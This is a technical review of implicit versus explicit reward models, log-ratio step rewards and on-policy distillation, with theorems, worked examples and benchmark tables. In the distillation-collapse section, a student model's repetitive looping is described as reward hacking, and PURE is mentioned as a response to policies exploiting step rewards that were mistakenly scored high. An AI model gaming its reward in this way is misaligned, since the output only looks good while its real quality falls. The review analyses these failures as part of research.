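One explanation was that an implicit model has a harder job. Its score for a response depends on its probability of writing that response, and writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that this explanation is wrong. (Razin also led the 2024 study of likelihood displacement.)

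They call a reward a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 states that an implicit reward can be such a verifier even if, for every prompt,

π(correct) ≤ π_ref(correct) × exp(δ/β).

The proof multiplies the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The result is the soft-optimal policy for a reward of δ for correct responses and 0 for all others. Its implicit rewards therefore separate the two groups by exactly δ, even though the policy may still produce correct responses very rarely.

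The researchers' test problem was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Ten vertices have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and one cycle accounts for 20 of them, because it can start at any vertex and run in either direction. If a graph has a single cycle, a reference policy that picks orderings at random is correct about 5.5 times in a million. With δ/β = 5, the implicit reward of the policy in the proof ranks every pair correctly, but the policy itself is correct only about once in 1,200 attempts, 148 times as often as the reference.

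The theorem supports the argument less strongly when the margin δ is large. For a verifier to reach that margin, every correct response must have a log-ratio at least δ/β above every incorrect one, so the verifier's odds of writing a correct response must be at least exp(δ/β) times the reference's. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a margin of 1 makes that factor e¹⁰⁰, and such a model would almost always write a correct cycle. But perfect ranking needs only a positive margin, so the argument still holds for accuracy.

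Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 random graphs with ten vertices. Each training pair contained one ordering of the vertices that formed a cycle and one that did not. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward models had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit ones 0.980, both too close to 1 to show that implicit rewards are better at this task. When asked to write a cycle for each of the 1,200 graphs, the implicit models never produced a correct one, so they clearly learned to check cycles without learning to find them.

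### Similar meanings and identical tokens

To find another cause, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step changes the score of a response outside the training data. They assumed that the step changes only the network's last layer, so the hidden representations stay fixed. The last layer is the linear scoring layer in an explicit model and, in an implicit model, the matrix that turns a hidden state into logits, with one row for each token in the vocabulary.

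Let h(y) be the representation of the prompt followed by the response y. A step with learning rate η on a training pair changes the explicit score of a new response y by

η g ⟨h(y), h(y_w) − h(y_l)⟩.

The angle brackets denote an inner product, and g = σ(r(y_l) − r(y_w)) is the weight from the DPO gradient. The new response gains if its representation is more closely aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. Its wording matters only through its representation, and pretrained representations encode much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of a preferred response should gain too.

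An implicit score is a sum over tokens, so its formula compares every token a in the new response with every token b in a training response. Each comparison contributes the inner product of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = 1[a = b] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ p(v) q(v).

Here p and q are the model's next-token distributions at the positions of a and b, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The change in score is η g β² times the difference between the summed contributions from the preferred response and those from the rejected one. ρ can be negative only when the tokens differ, especially if each would be likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

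Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The possible answers are single words, and "yes" is preferred to "no" in a training pair. The table represents each answer as a single number, chosen so that "sure" resembles "yes" and "never" resembles "no". The hidden state before the answer has length 1.

| | Yes (preferred) | No (rejected) | Sure | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
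| Representation | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Change in explicit score (× ηg) | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Change in implicit score (× ηgβ²) | 0.7 | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

For "sure" compared with "yes", ρ is −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.34 = −0.46. Compared with "no", it is −0.4 − 0.1 + 0.34 = −0.16. Subtracting gives −0.30, so "sure" loses score even though it means the same as the preferred answer. "Never" loses the same amount, so the implicit model has learned nothing about how to rank the two, while the explicit model has learned to score "sure" higher.

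Theorem 2 generalizes this result. It assumes fixed representations, one-token responses, a small enough learning rate, and training pairs that both models can fit. Gradient descent then brings both models to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. For two answers that never occur in the training data, the implicit scores remain equal throughout training because the loss never changes those tokens' rows in the matrix, so accuracy stays at 50%. The explicit model can do better, since it eventually ranks correctly at least every new pair that the max-margin separator gets right. This separator is the direction that most widely separates the preferred and rejected training representations.

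These assumptions are narrow, because a new response of ordinary length reuses many tokens from the training data, and training normally also changes the hidden states. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts when the responses stay the same.

### The paraphrase test

The researchers next trained all the parameters of four small language models, using prompts that asked for agreement or disagreement with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers and four disagreeing ones, and the training pairs preferred the agreeing answers. Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, but the accuracy of implicit rewards fell to about 2%.

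An accuracy of 2% is far below the 50% in Theorem 2, so training must have reversed the ranking of the paraphrases. This may be because the paraphrased agreeing answers began with "My response would be", and two of the four original disagreeing answers began with "My judgement". If training lowered the score of "My" at the start of an answer, it would also have lowered the scores of the agreeing paraphrases. This would fit the claim that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens. But there were only two paraphrases on each side, so different wording might have given a much less extreme result.

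### Tests on chat and mathematics

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains solutions to math problems. Both kinds of reward model fitted their training data about equally well. The table gives percentage accuracy on new pairs, averaged over the six models and three runs of each.

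| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
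| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, all four versions | 46.7 to 48.7 | 43.3 to 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately than explicit ones when the wording is new, but as accurately or more so when the domain is new. After training on chat, implicit rewards averaged 72.0% accuracy on mathematics and code, compared with 62.1% for explicit ones. Their theory doesn't explain this substantial advantage. After training on mathematics, the averages in new domains were nearly equal, at 51.7% and 50.5%. Implicit rewards were much more accurate on code, but both types scored at or below chance on chat.

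The chat results support the claim about wording less clearly than they first appear to. Explicit rewards were more accurate on reworded responses, but they were already 10.6 points more accurate on the original ones. Paraphrasing and translation reduced the margin over random guessing by about a third for both kinds of reward. Implicit rewards also did better on French translations than on English paraphrases, although the French responses presumably share fewer tokens with the training data. Razin and colleagues reply that a new pair from the same dataset also involves a change of wording, which would explain the gap on the original responses.

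The mathematics results are much stronger evidence. After training on RewardMATH, the accuracy of implicit rewards fell from 97.2% to 51.5% on mathematics pairs from another source, while that of explicit rewards rose to 98.8%. The explicit model may have scored so high by detecting a feature that correct solutions in both datasets share, such as length or layout, without checking the mathematics.

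Further tests narrow down the cause. The gap remained when the researchers gave the explicit model the average hidden state across the response, and when they removed the reference from the implicit reward. They also trained generative verifiers, which score a response by their probability of calling it good. These verifiers use the same vocabulary matrix as an implicit model, yet after training on UltraFeedback they reached 71.4% on new pairs and 66.6% on reworded ones. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens, not from using that matrix.

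The amount of data may also matter. Lin and colleagues found no average gap on new pairs from the training dataset. Their datasets had at least 22,000 comparisons, and they tuned each kind of model separately.

### Benchmark evidence from 2026

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested how well 24 reward models adapt to different preferences. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then a prompt tailored to each. A prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation suited to teenagers. The reward model should give the highest score to the response that fits the prompt.

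| Reward model | Type | Correct in pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

The gap of almost 15 points between the Skywork model and the DPO model can't be attributed to the scoring formula alone, because the models also have different starting points and training data. Skywork's developers also built their model to rank responses, whereas the DPO model is mainly meant to write them. The gap narrows to 7.3 points between the two Tulu models, which share a backbone but may differ in their training comparisons, settings or earlier fine-tuning. RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model, did no better than guessing, which shows how much these other factors matter.

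Zhou and Li also reworded the prompts and checked whether each model still ranked all four responses in the same order. The DPO model did so 58.8% of the time and the Skywork model 58.0%. The theory of Razin and colleagues predicts problems when the responses are reworded, so these results from rewording prompts don't contradict it.

### The same optimum from different training

The theorem on DPO's rewards establishes which preferences a log-ratio can express. With unlimited comparisons among all responses, only one set of reward differences fits the data, and a flexible enough implicit or explicit reward model would learn it. A few thousand comparisons leave most differences undetermined, so many rewards fit the data equally well, and which one training finds depends on how the model's parameters produce the score.

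In the example with "yes" and "no", both models can fit the training pair perfectly, and each resulting reward could be rewritten in the other model's form. But the update that raises "yes" also changes the scores of responses that nobody compared, such as "sure" and "never". These changes depend on the model, so the two models rank those responses differently.

### Why fit a reward first?

RLHF trains a reward model on human comparisons before training the policy, and this extra step can't add information about what people prefer. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the step makes no difference if reward models and policies can express the same functions and optimization is exact. When the objective includes a reference policy, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best policy.

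Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with an online version by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. Both versions used the DPO loss with the same settings. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, an explicit reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The researchers trained the reward model on the same human comparisons they used for ordinary DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than ordinary DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO.

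Their explanation is that a reward is often a simpler function than its optimal policy. A model can judge a finished summary by looking only at that summary, but to choose the next token optimally it needs the soft value V, which takes into account every way the text could continue. If networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples, they will learn the reward more accurately than the policy from the same comparisons, even though rewards and policies correspond one to one. Reinforcement learning can then compute the policy from the reward without more human judgments. DPO has to learn the result of that computation directly from the comparisons, because its log-ratios at the optimum are soft advantages.

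Several results fit this account. Explicit rewards predicted held-out preferences best, followed by log-probabilities trained without a reference and then by DPO's log-ratios. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well for picking summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training hardly helped, so the benefit does not seem to come from the number of new samples.

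Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the benefit would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. They tried two-word summaries, for which choosing tokens requires little planning, and online training gained only about one point. They then used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, as the true reward. Judging by this score requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knows it can write it out. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so some improvement was still possible.

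Razin and colleagues accept that this account may explain why policies trained by RLHF and DPO differ, but deny that it explains the difference in ranking accuracy. Theorem 1 alone can't settle whether they are right, because it proves that a policy exists whose log-ratios rank responses perfectly, but not that a network can learn it from limited data. The next-token probabilities of that policy depend on how many ways a partial route can still become a cycle, which is hard to calculate. The Hamiltonian experiment is better evidence, because implicit reward models learned to rank from 1,000 pairs on a task where finding an answer is much harder than checking it.

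The main result on Reddit summaries fits either explanation. The policy keeps producing new wordings during online training, and explicit rewards may rank those better because they depend less on particular tokens. The ROUGE-L result also fits both, since a reward based on exact words gives no advantage to a model that responds to meaning. The two-word result favors Swamy and colleagues' explanation. Theorem 2 concerns one-token answers, so if sensitivity to tokens were the main cause, very short summaries might be expected to show a large advantage for explicit rewards. However, such summaries probably reuse many of the same words, and Theorem 2 applies only to words absent from the training data.

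## Log-ratios used as rewards for further training, 2023 to 2026

A log-ratio can rank finished responses and also guide another model. Dense-Path REINFORCE took its log-ratios from two checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning. Other methods took theirs from models trained on preferences, on outcome labels, or by reinforcement learning.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the same calculation as proxy tuning. The method steers a large pretrained model during generation by adding the log-ratio of a small model's probabilities after and before fine-tuning to the large model's log-probabilities. Suppose the large model gives two words equal probability, and fine-tuning multiplied the small model's probability of the first word by 1.5 and halved that of the second. The combined model then favors the first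 word by 3 to 1. In the experiments, a larger pretrained model mainly improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly improved helpfulness. The method needs no further training, but it runs three models for every token.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

A solution to a mathematics problem can go wrong at any step, so some reward models score each step instead of only the final answer. Training them usually requires a label for every step, which is expensive. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that outcome labels are enough if the score of a whole solution is the log-ratio r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

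To see why, take a partial solution s and average exp(r̂(y)/β) over the ways in which the reference might finish it. This exponential is π(y)/π_ref(y), which is the ratio for s times the ratio for the rest of the solution. The average of the second factor is

Σ π_ref(rest|s) × π(rest|s)/π_ref(rest|s) = Σ π(rest|s) = 1,

which leaves

β log E[exp(r̂(y)/β)] = β log(π(s)/π_ref(s)).

The right-hand side is β times the sum of the log-ratios of the tokens written so far. The left-hand side is a log-mean-exponential of the final scores, which is the soft value of the partial solution. The reward for a step is the change in this value, which equals β times the sum of the log-ratios of the step's tokens.

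The identity holds for any two models, trained or not. Outcome labels matter because they make the final score track correctness, and the step values can't be better than that score.

The values are also optimistic when β is small. Suppose correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones 0, ignoring a constant that depends on the prompt, and a bad step cuts the reference model's chance of finishing correctly from 50% to 10%. The expected score falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but at β = 0.1 the soft value falls only from 0.93 to 0.77, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the best continuations.

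The identity also restricts the level of the scores. When s is just the prompt, it makes the average of exp(r̂(y)/β) under the reference equal to 1. If the reference solves a problem 80% of the time and all correct solutions get the same score, that score can't exceed β log 1.25, which is 0.011 at β = 0.05. A model trained with a cross-entropy loss that treats σ(r̂(y)) as the probability that a solution is correct could then give correct solutions a probability of at most 50.3%. Wrong solutions can still score far lower, so the model can rank solutions to the same problem well without giving accurate probabilities.

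On MATH, several ways of training the log-ratio beat the baselines, and cross-entropy balanced accuracy and compute especially well. Adding more solutions per problem helped more than adding problems. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd, which judges a step by sampling continuations and checking their answers, did not improve results further. This fits the theory, because those labels also come from outcomes. Human judgments of individual steps might still add information.

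PRIME, a 2025 method, uses these step rewards in reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the scoring model keeps learning from outcome labels on the policy's newest responses. The policy update combines the step rewards with the outcome itself, measured against the other responses to the same prompt.

In theory, the step rewards need not change what the policy learns. Their sum from one token to the end is the score of the finished response minus the value of the text before that token. That value doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next, so subtracting it reduces noise in the update without changing the average. In practice, the scoring model makes mistakes. The survey describes another method, PURE, motivated by the concern that adding up imperfect step rewards lets a policy exploit steps with mistakenly high scores.

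### The log-ratio in place of a critic

PRIME still needs a separate scoring model. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the log-ratio of the policy being trained to replace the critic, PPO's separate value network. GRPO also avoids a critic, but it gives every token in a response the same credit.

Kang and colleagues define V as the ordinary expected reward from a state, leaving out future KL penalties. The relation between log-ratios and values then gains a term:

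β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − β KL(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s).

KL(s) is the divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions at s. When the equation is summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel and the right-hand side becomes the final reward minus V(s₀). VIMPO estimates V(s₀) as the average reward of the responses sampled for the prompt, and trains the policy to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. The loss also includes a PPO-style term that uses the left-hand side at each token as that token's advantage.

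Leaving out future penalties changes the optimum slightly. In the earlier two-letter example, the soft-optimal policy starts with A 71% of the time, and a policy that satisfies VIMPO's equations does so 75% of the time.

Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, VIMPO averaged 39.5% on four mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 37.4%. With a quarter of the training rewards flipped at random, VIMPO averaged 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO 32.2%. Random flips at this rate halve the average reward gap between right and wrong answers but don't reverse it, so a method that fits averages should tolerate them. The experiments used a single random seed. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so VIMPO's advantage could come partly from having a reference policy.

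### Distillation as KL-regularized reinforcement learning

In PRIME and VIMPO, a loss ties the log-ratio to outcomes. Distillation instead uses probabilities from a finished teacher. On-policy distillation trains a student to match the teacher's token probabilities on text that the student wrote, by minimizing KL(π‖π_T), where π is the student and π_T the teacher. Adding and subtracting log π_ref gives

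−KL(π‖π_T) = E[log π_T(y) − log π(y)]

= E[log π_T(y) − log π_ref(y)] − E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

= E[log(π_T(y)/π_ref(y))] − KL(π‖π_ref).

The last line is the KL-regularized objective with β = 1 and the teacher's log-ratio as the reward. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An RL View of OPD*, stress that this is an exact restatement and adds no new regularization. With a uniform reference, the objective becomes the maximum entropy objective with the teacher's log-probability as the reward. They use the connection to design a method that learns from stored responses as well as new ones. The method performed comparably to ordinary on-policy distillation with a quarter as many batches of generated text.

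The algebra works for any reference because the two reference terms cancel, so it can't show that a particular log-ratio measures quality. The choice of reference matters once the reward and the penalty have different weights.

### Extrapolating past the teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, multiply the reward by a factor λ. The optimal student is then

π(y) ∝ π_T(y)^λ π_ref(y)^(1−λ).

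The new policy equals the teacher at λ = 1 and lies between the reference and the teacher when λ is between 0 and 1. When λ is above 1, it goes past the teacher in the direction away from the reference. If the teacher is soft-optimal for some reward at temperature β, the new policy is soft-optimal for the same reward at temperature β/λ. In the three-response example, setting λ = 2 with the β = 1 policy as the teacher gives exactly the β = 0.5 policy, which raises the probability of the best response from 0.373 to 0.715.

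To test this, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on mathematics and, separately, on code. They then distilled each trained model back into the original. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics and three coding benchmarks.

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
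| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9, so extra training alone does not explain the student's lead. The lead was smaller against a teacher trained for 1,200 steps, with the student scoring 52.2 and the teacher 51.9. Responses also grew longer as λ increased, and λ = 1.5 could make training unstable.

If the teacher is larger than the student, two natural references are the student's starting point and the teacher's own earlier version. The teacher's earlier version gave better results, which makes sense because a large model differs from a small one in much more than what reinforcement learning changed.

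*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from the same extrapolation. It averages accuracy on three sets of competition problems for four students, each starting from an earlier version of its teacher.

| | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 39.0 | 62.8 | 7.0 | 15.1 |
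| Teacher | 55.3 | 65.6 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 52.9 | 59.2 | 1.1 | 12.9 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 7.0 | 12.2 |

With extrapolation, the student ended below the teacher every time, and on Qwen3-4B it lost 14 points. The researchers attribute this to noise. Each update evaluates the log-ratio at a single sampled token, and extrapolation multiplies the variance of the added term by (λ − 1)². However, they report that the total variance is lowest near λ = 1.14. Since the variance is quadratic in λ, it should be slightly lower at 1.25 than at 1, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline at 1.25. It better explains the decline at λ = 2, where they measured 12.6 times the variance at λ = 1.

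The length of training may matter more. Yang and colleagues used 50 steps in their same-size experiments and warned that more could hurt. Li, Chen and colleagues used 500, and their run at λ = 1.25 on R1-Distill-1.5B peaked by step 150. Even without extrapolation, distillation left three of their four students several points below the teacher and made three worse than they were before training. Their method extrapolates the network's hidden states instead of its probabilities. Its average score was slightly above the teacher's on all four teacher-student pairs, but on three the margin was within the variation between random seeds.

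### Direct On-Policy Distillation

Plain distillation has an obvious limit when the teacher is weaker than the student. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, wanted to run reinforcement learning on a small model, where it is cheap, and transfer the improvement to a stronger one. Their reward is the small model's log-ratio after and before reinforcement learning:

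Δ(y) = log π_T(y) − log π_T,ref(y).

The penalty keeps the student near its own starting point π_S, with weight α. The optimum for whole responses is

π(y) ∝ π_S(y) (π_T(y)/π_T,ref(y))^(1/α).

If the small model is soft-optimal for a reward r at temperature β, the student's resulting policy is proportional to π_S(y) exp(r(y)/(αβ)). KL-regularized reinforcement learning on r would give the student the same policy, but this method requires no further evaluations of r.

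In the main experiments, the small model was R1-Distill-1.5B, and JustRL-1.5B was the same model after reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, by reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
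| Qwen3-1.7B, by transfer | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, by transfer | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, by transfer | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B were already better than the teacher, and both still improved. Plain distillation from the same teacher lowered R1-Distill-7B from 56.7 to about 50 on AIME 2024. A second pair of small models, from a different training pipeline, raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0 and R1-Distill-7B from 56.3 to 61.2. These tests have only 30 problems a year, so a ten-point gain means about three more problems solved on a typical attempt.

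When student and teacher came from different model families, the overlap between their most likely tokens stayed fairly low throughout training, so the students did not simply copy the teacher.

Training Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 processors. Feng and colleagues compare this with a project that reached a similar score by direct reinforcement learning on 32 A100s for at least a week. The four hours exclude the time spent training the small model, which can be ignored only if that model already exists. In their own comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. Training the small model and transferring the result to the 7B model therefore took about half as long as training the 7B model directly for the same number of steps, and it gave higher accuracy.

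### Is the log-ratio the teacher's reward?

Feng and colleagues describe the log-ratio as mathematically equivalent to the reward that trained the small model. The equivalence requires the small model to be close to the optimum of a KL-regularized objective. But the KL coefficient was zero in the reinforcement learning runs they carried out themselves, and also for the teachers in *Learning beyond Teacher*. Other groups trained the small models behind the main AIME results, so we can't infer from these settings whether those models were trained with a KL penalty.

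Without a penalty, rewards of 0 and 1 have no unique optimal policy, and every optimal policy has a log-ratio of minus infinity for wrong answers. The small model is still soft-optimal for the reward β Δ(y), but this relationship holds for almost any pair of models.

Early stopping offers a partial defense. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning without a penalty, each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηr(y)), where η is the step size, and then renormalizes. After n updates the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(nηr(y)), which is soft-optimal with β = 1/(nη), so fewer updates act like a stronger penalty. The finding that a checkpoint from step 300 transferred a weaker improvement than later ones is consistent with this.

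A policy trained with GRPO only resembles the soft-optimal policy, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If right and wrong answers differ in reward by 1, the difference becomes 2 when half the answers in the group are right and about 3.3 when a tenth are. The effective temperature therefore varies between problems, and the log-ratio is not the reward divided by a single β.

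Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, tested more directly whether the log-ratio ranks correct answers above wrong ones for the same pair of small models. They sampled solutions from R1-Distill-1.5B and sorted them by the average difference between the log-probabilities that JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B gave each token. Solutions with higher scores were shorter and more often correct, so for this pair the log-ratio carried information about correctness, whatever penalty the training used. The test covered only the small model's own solutions, and the scores may be less reliable on text written by a stronger student.

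### A reward of unknown scale

Even if the teacher is exactly soft-optimal, the two checkpoints determine only r/β. Economists have the same problem of scale with choice data. The student's penalty weight α therefore has no natural value. In the experiments, the best fixed α differed between teacher-student pairs, and a higher average reward during training did not reliably mean higher accuracy.

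Feng and colleagues deal with this by adjusting α during training. They raise α by 1% when the average token reward on the student's text is positive and lower it by 1% when the average is negative, keeping α between 0.5 and 2.5. The average log-ratio is positive under the teacher's own token probabilities and negative under those of its earlier version, so the rule strengthens the penalty once the student's tokens look more like the teacher's than like the earlier version's. This is a sensible way to limit drift, but it doesn't recover β.

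Drift matters because the log-ratio can be large and meaningless on text to which both small models assign very low probability. This may be why longer training responses did not help. Qwen3-1.7B moved further in the teacher's direction when trained on responses of up to 6,000 tokens than with a limit of 2,000, but its average AIME score at the same point in training was lower (45.6 compared with 48.8).

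### Rewards that stop at the next token

The formula for the optimal student concerns whole responses, so the credit for a token should include the log-ratios of the tokens that follow. Feng and colleagues give each token only its own log-ratio, a shortcut that is also common in plain distillation. They average over the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, which removes most of the noise that comes from sampling one token. Apart from that cutoff, the best student under this simplified objective satisfies

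π(a|s) ∝ π_S(a|s) (π_T(a|s)/π_T,ref(a|s))^(1/α)

at every state. With α = 1, this is the distribution that Mitchell and colleagues computed during generation. Direct On-Policy Distillation builds it into the student, which then needs no help from the small models when it writes.

For a soft-optimal teacher, a token's log-ratio already includes future rewards but, as in proxy tuning, it is calculated as if the small model will write the rest. In the two-letter example, only AA earns a reward, and the small reference follows A with another A half of the time. Suppose the student also starts with A half of the time before training, and α and β are 1. The table compares how often the student should start with A after training with how often it does under the simplified objective.

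| Student's chance of a second A before training | Best policy starts with A | Simplified objective |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 71% |
| 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 79% | 71% |

The simplified objective gives the same answer in every row because the small model's log-ratio for the first letter is fixed. The objective's error disappears when the student continues the text as the small reference would. The small model's log-ratio would undervalue a promising but difficult approach that the small model usually fails to finish but a stronger student could exploit.

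### Collapse and narrow generalization

Distillation can also fail badly when the teacher and student share no training history. When Cui and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of the student's responses reached the 8,192-token limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher reached the limit in 2.1% of its own responses and was never severely repetitive. Even before training, the student's rare repetitive responses were among those the teacher scored highest.

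A likely reason is that repetition is easy for language models to predict. A teacher that would almost never start a loop can still assign high probability to the next words of a loop the student has started.

The researchers call the student's looping reward hacking, and the training loss did settle normally. But the exact objective is not the cause, since its optimum is the teacher, which doesn't loop. Token-by-token training gives little weight to the decision that starts a loop and a lot to the many predictable tokens inside it. Excluding responses that reached the length limit from the loss raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%, although this removed about 90% of the responses. Starting from a student that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%.

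In the successful runs, distillation mostly made existing solutions easier to find. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, R1-Distill-1.5B's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But after extra sampling and manual checks, Cui and colleagues found no problem that only the trained student could solve. This is expected, because a soft-optimal policy reweights outputs its reference can already produce. The gain still matters because some problems went from rarely solved to usually solved, and a user seldom draws a thousand samples.

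In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested distilled models on problems unlike those used in training. They trained teachers from Qwen3-8B on three mathematics datasets and distilled each one back into the original model. On benchmarks similar to the training problems, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original model, and their teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

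Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers grouped the benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as similar to the training data only if all three teachers kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so the other group was bound to include losses. A second experiment, less open to this objection, used narrow training problems and a teacher, Qwen3-32B, that generally outperformed the student on the harder problems too. The students still ended 3.0 points below their starting level on those problems. The loss disappeared when Wang and colleagues combined a stronger teacher with broader training data.
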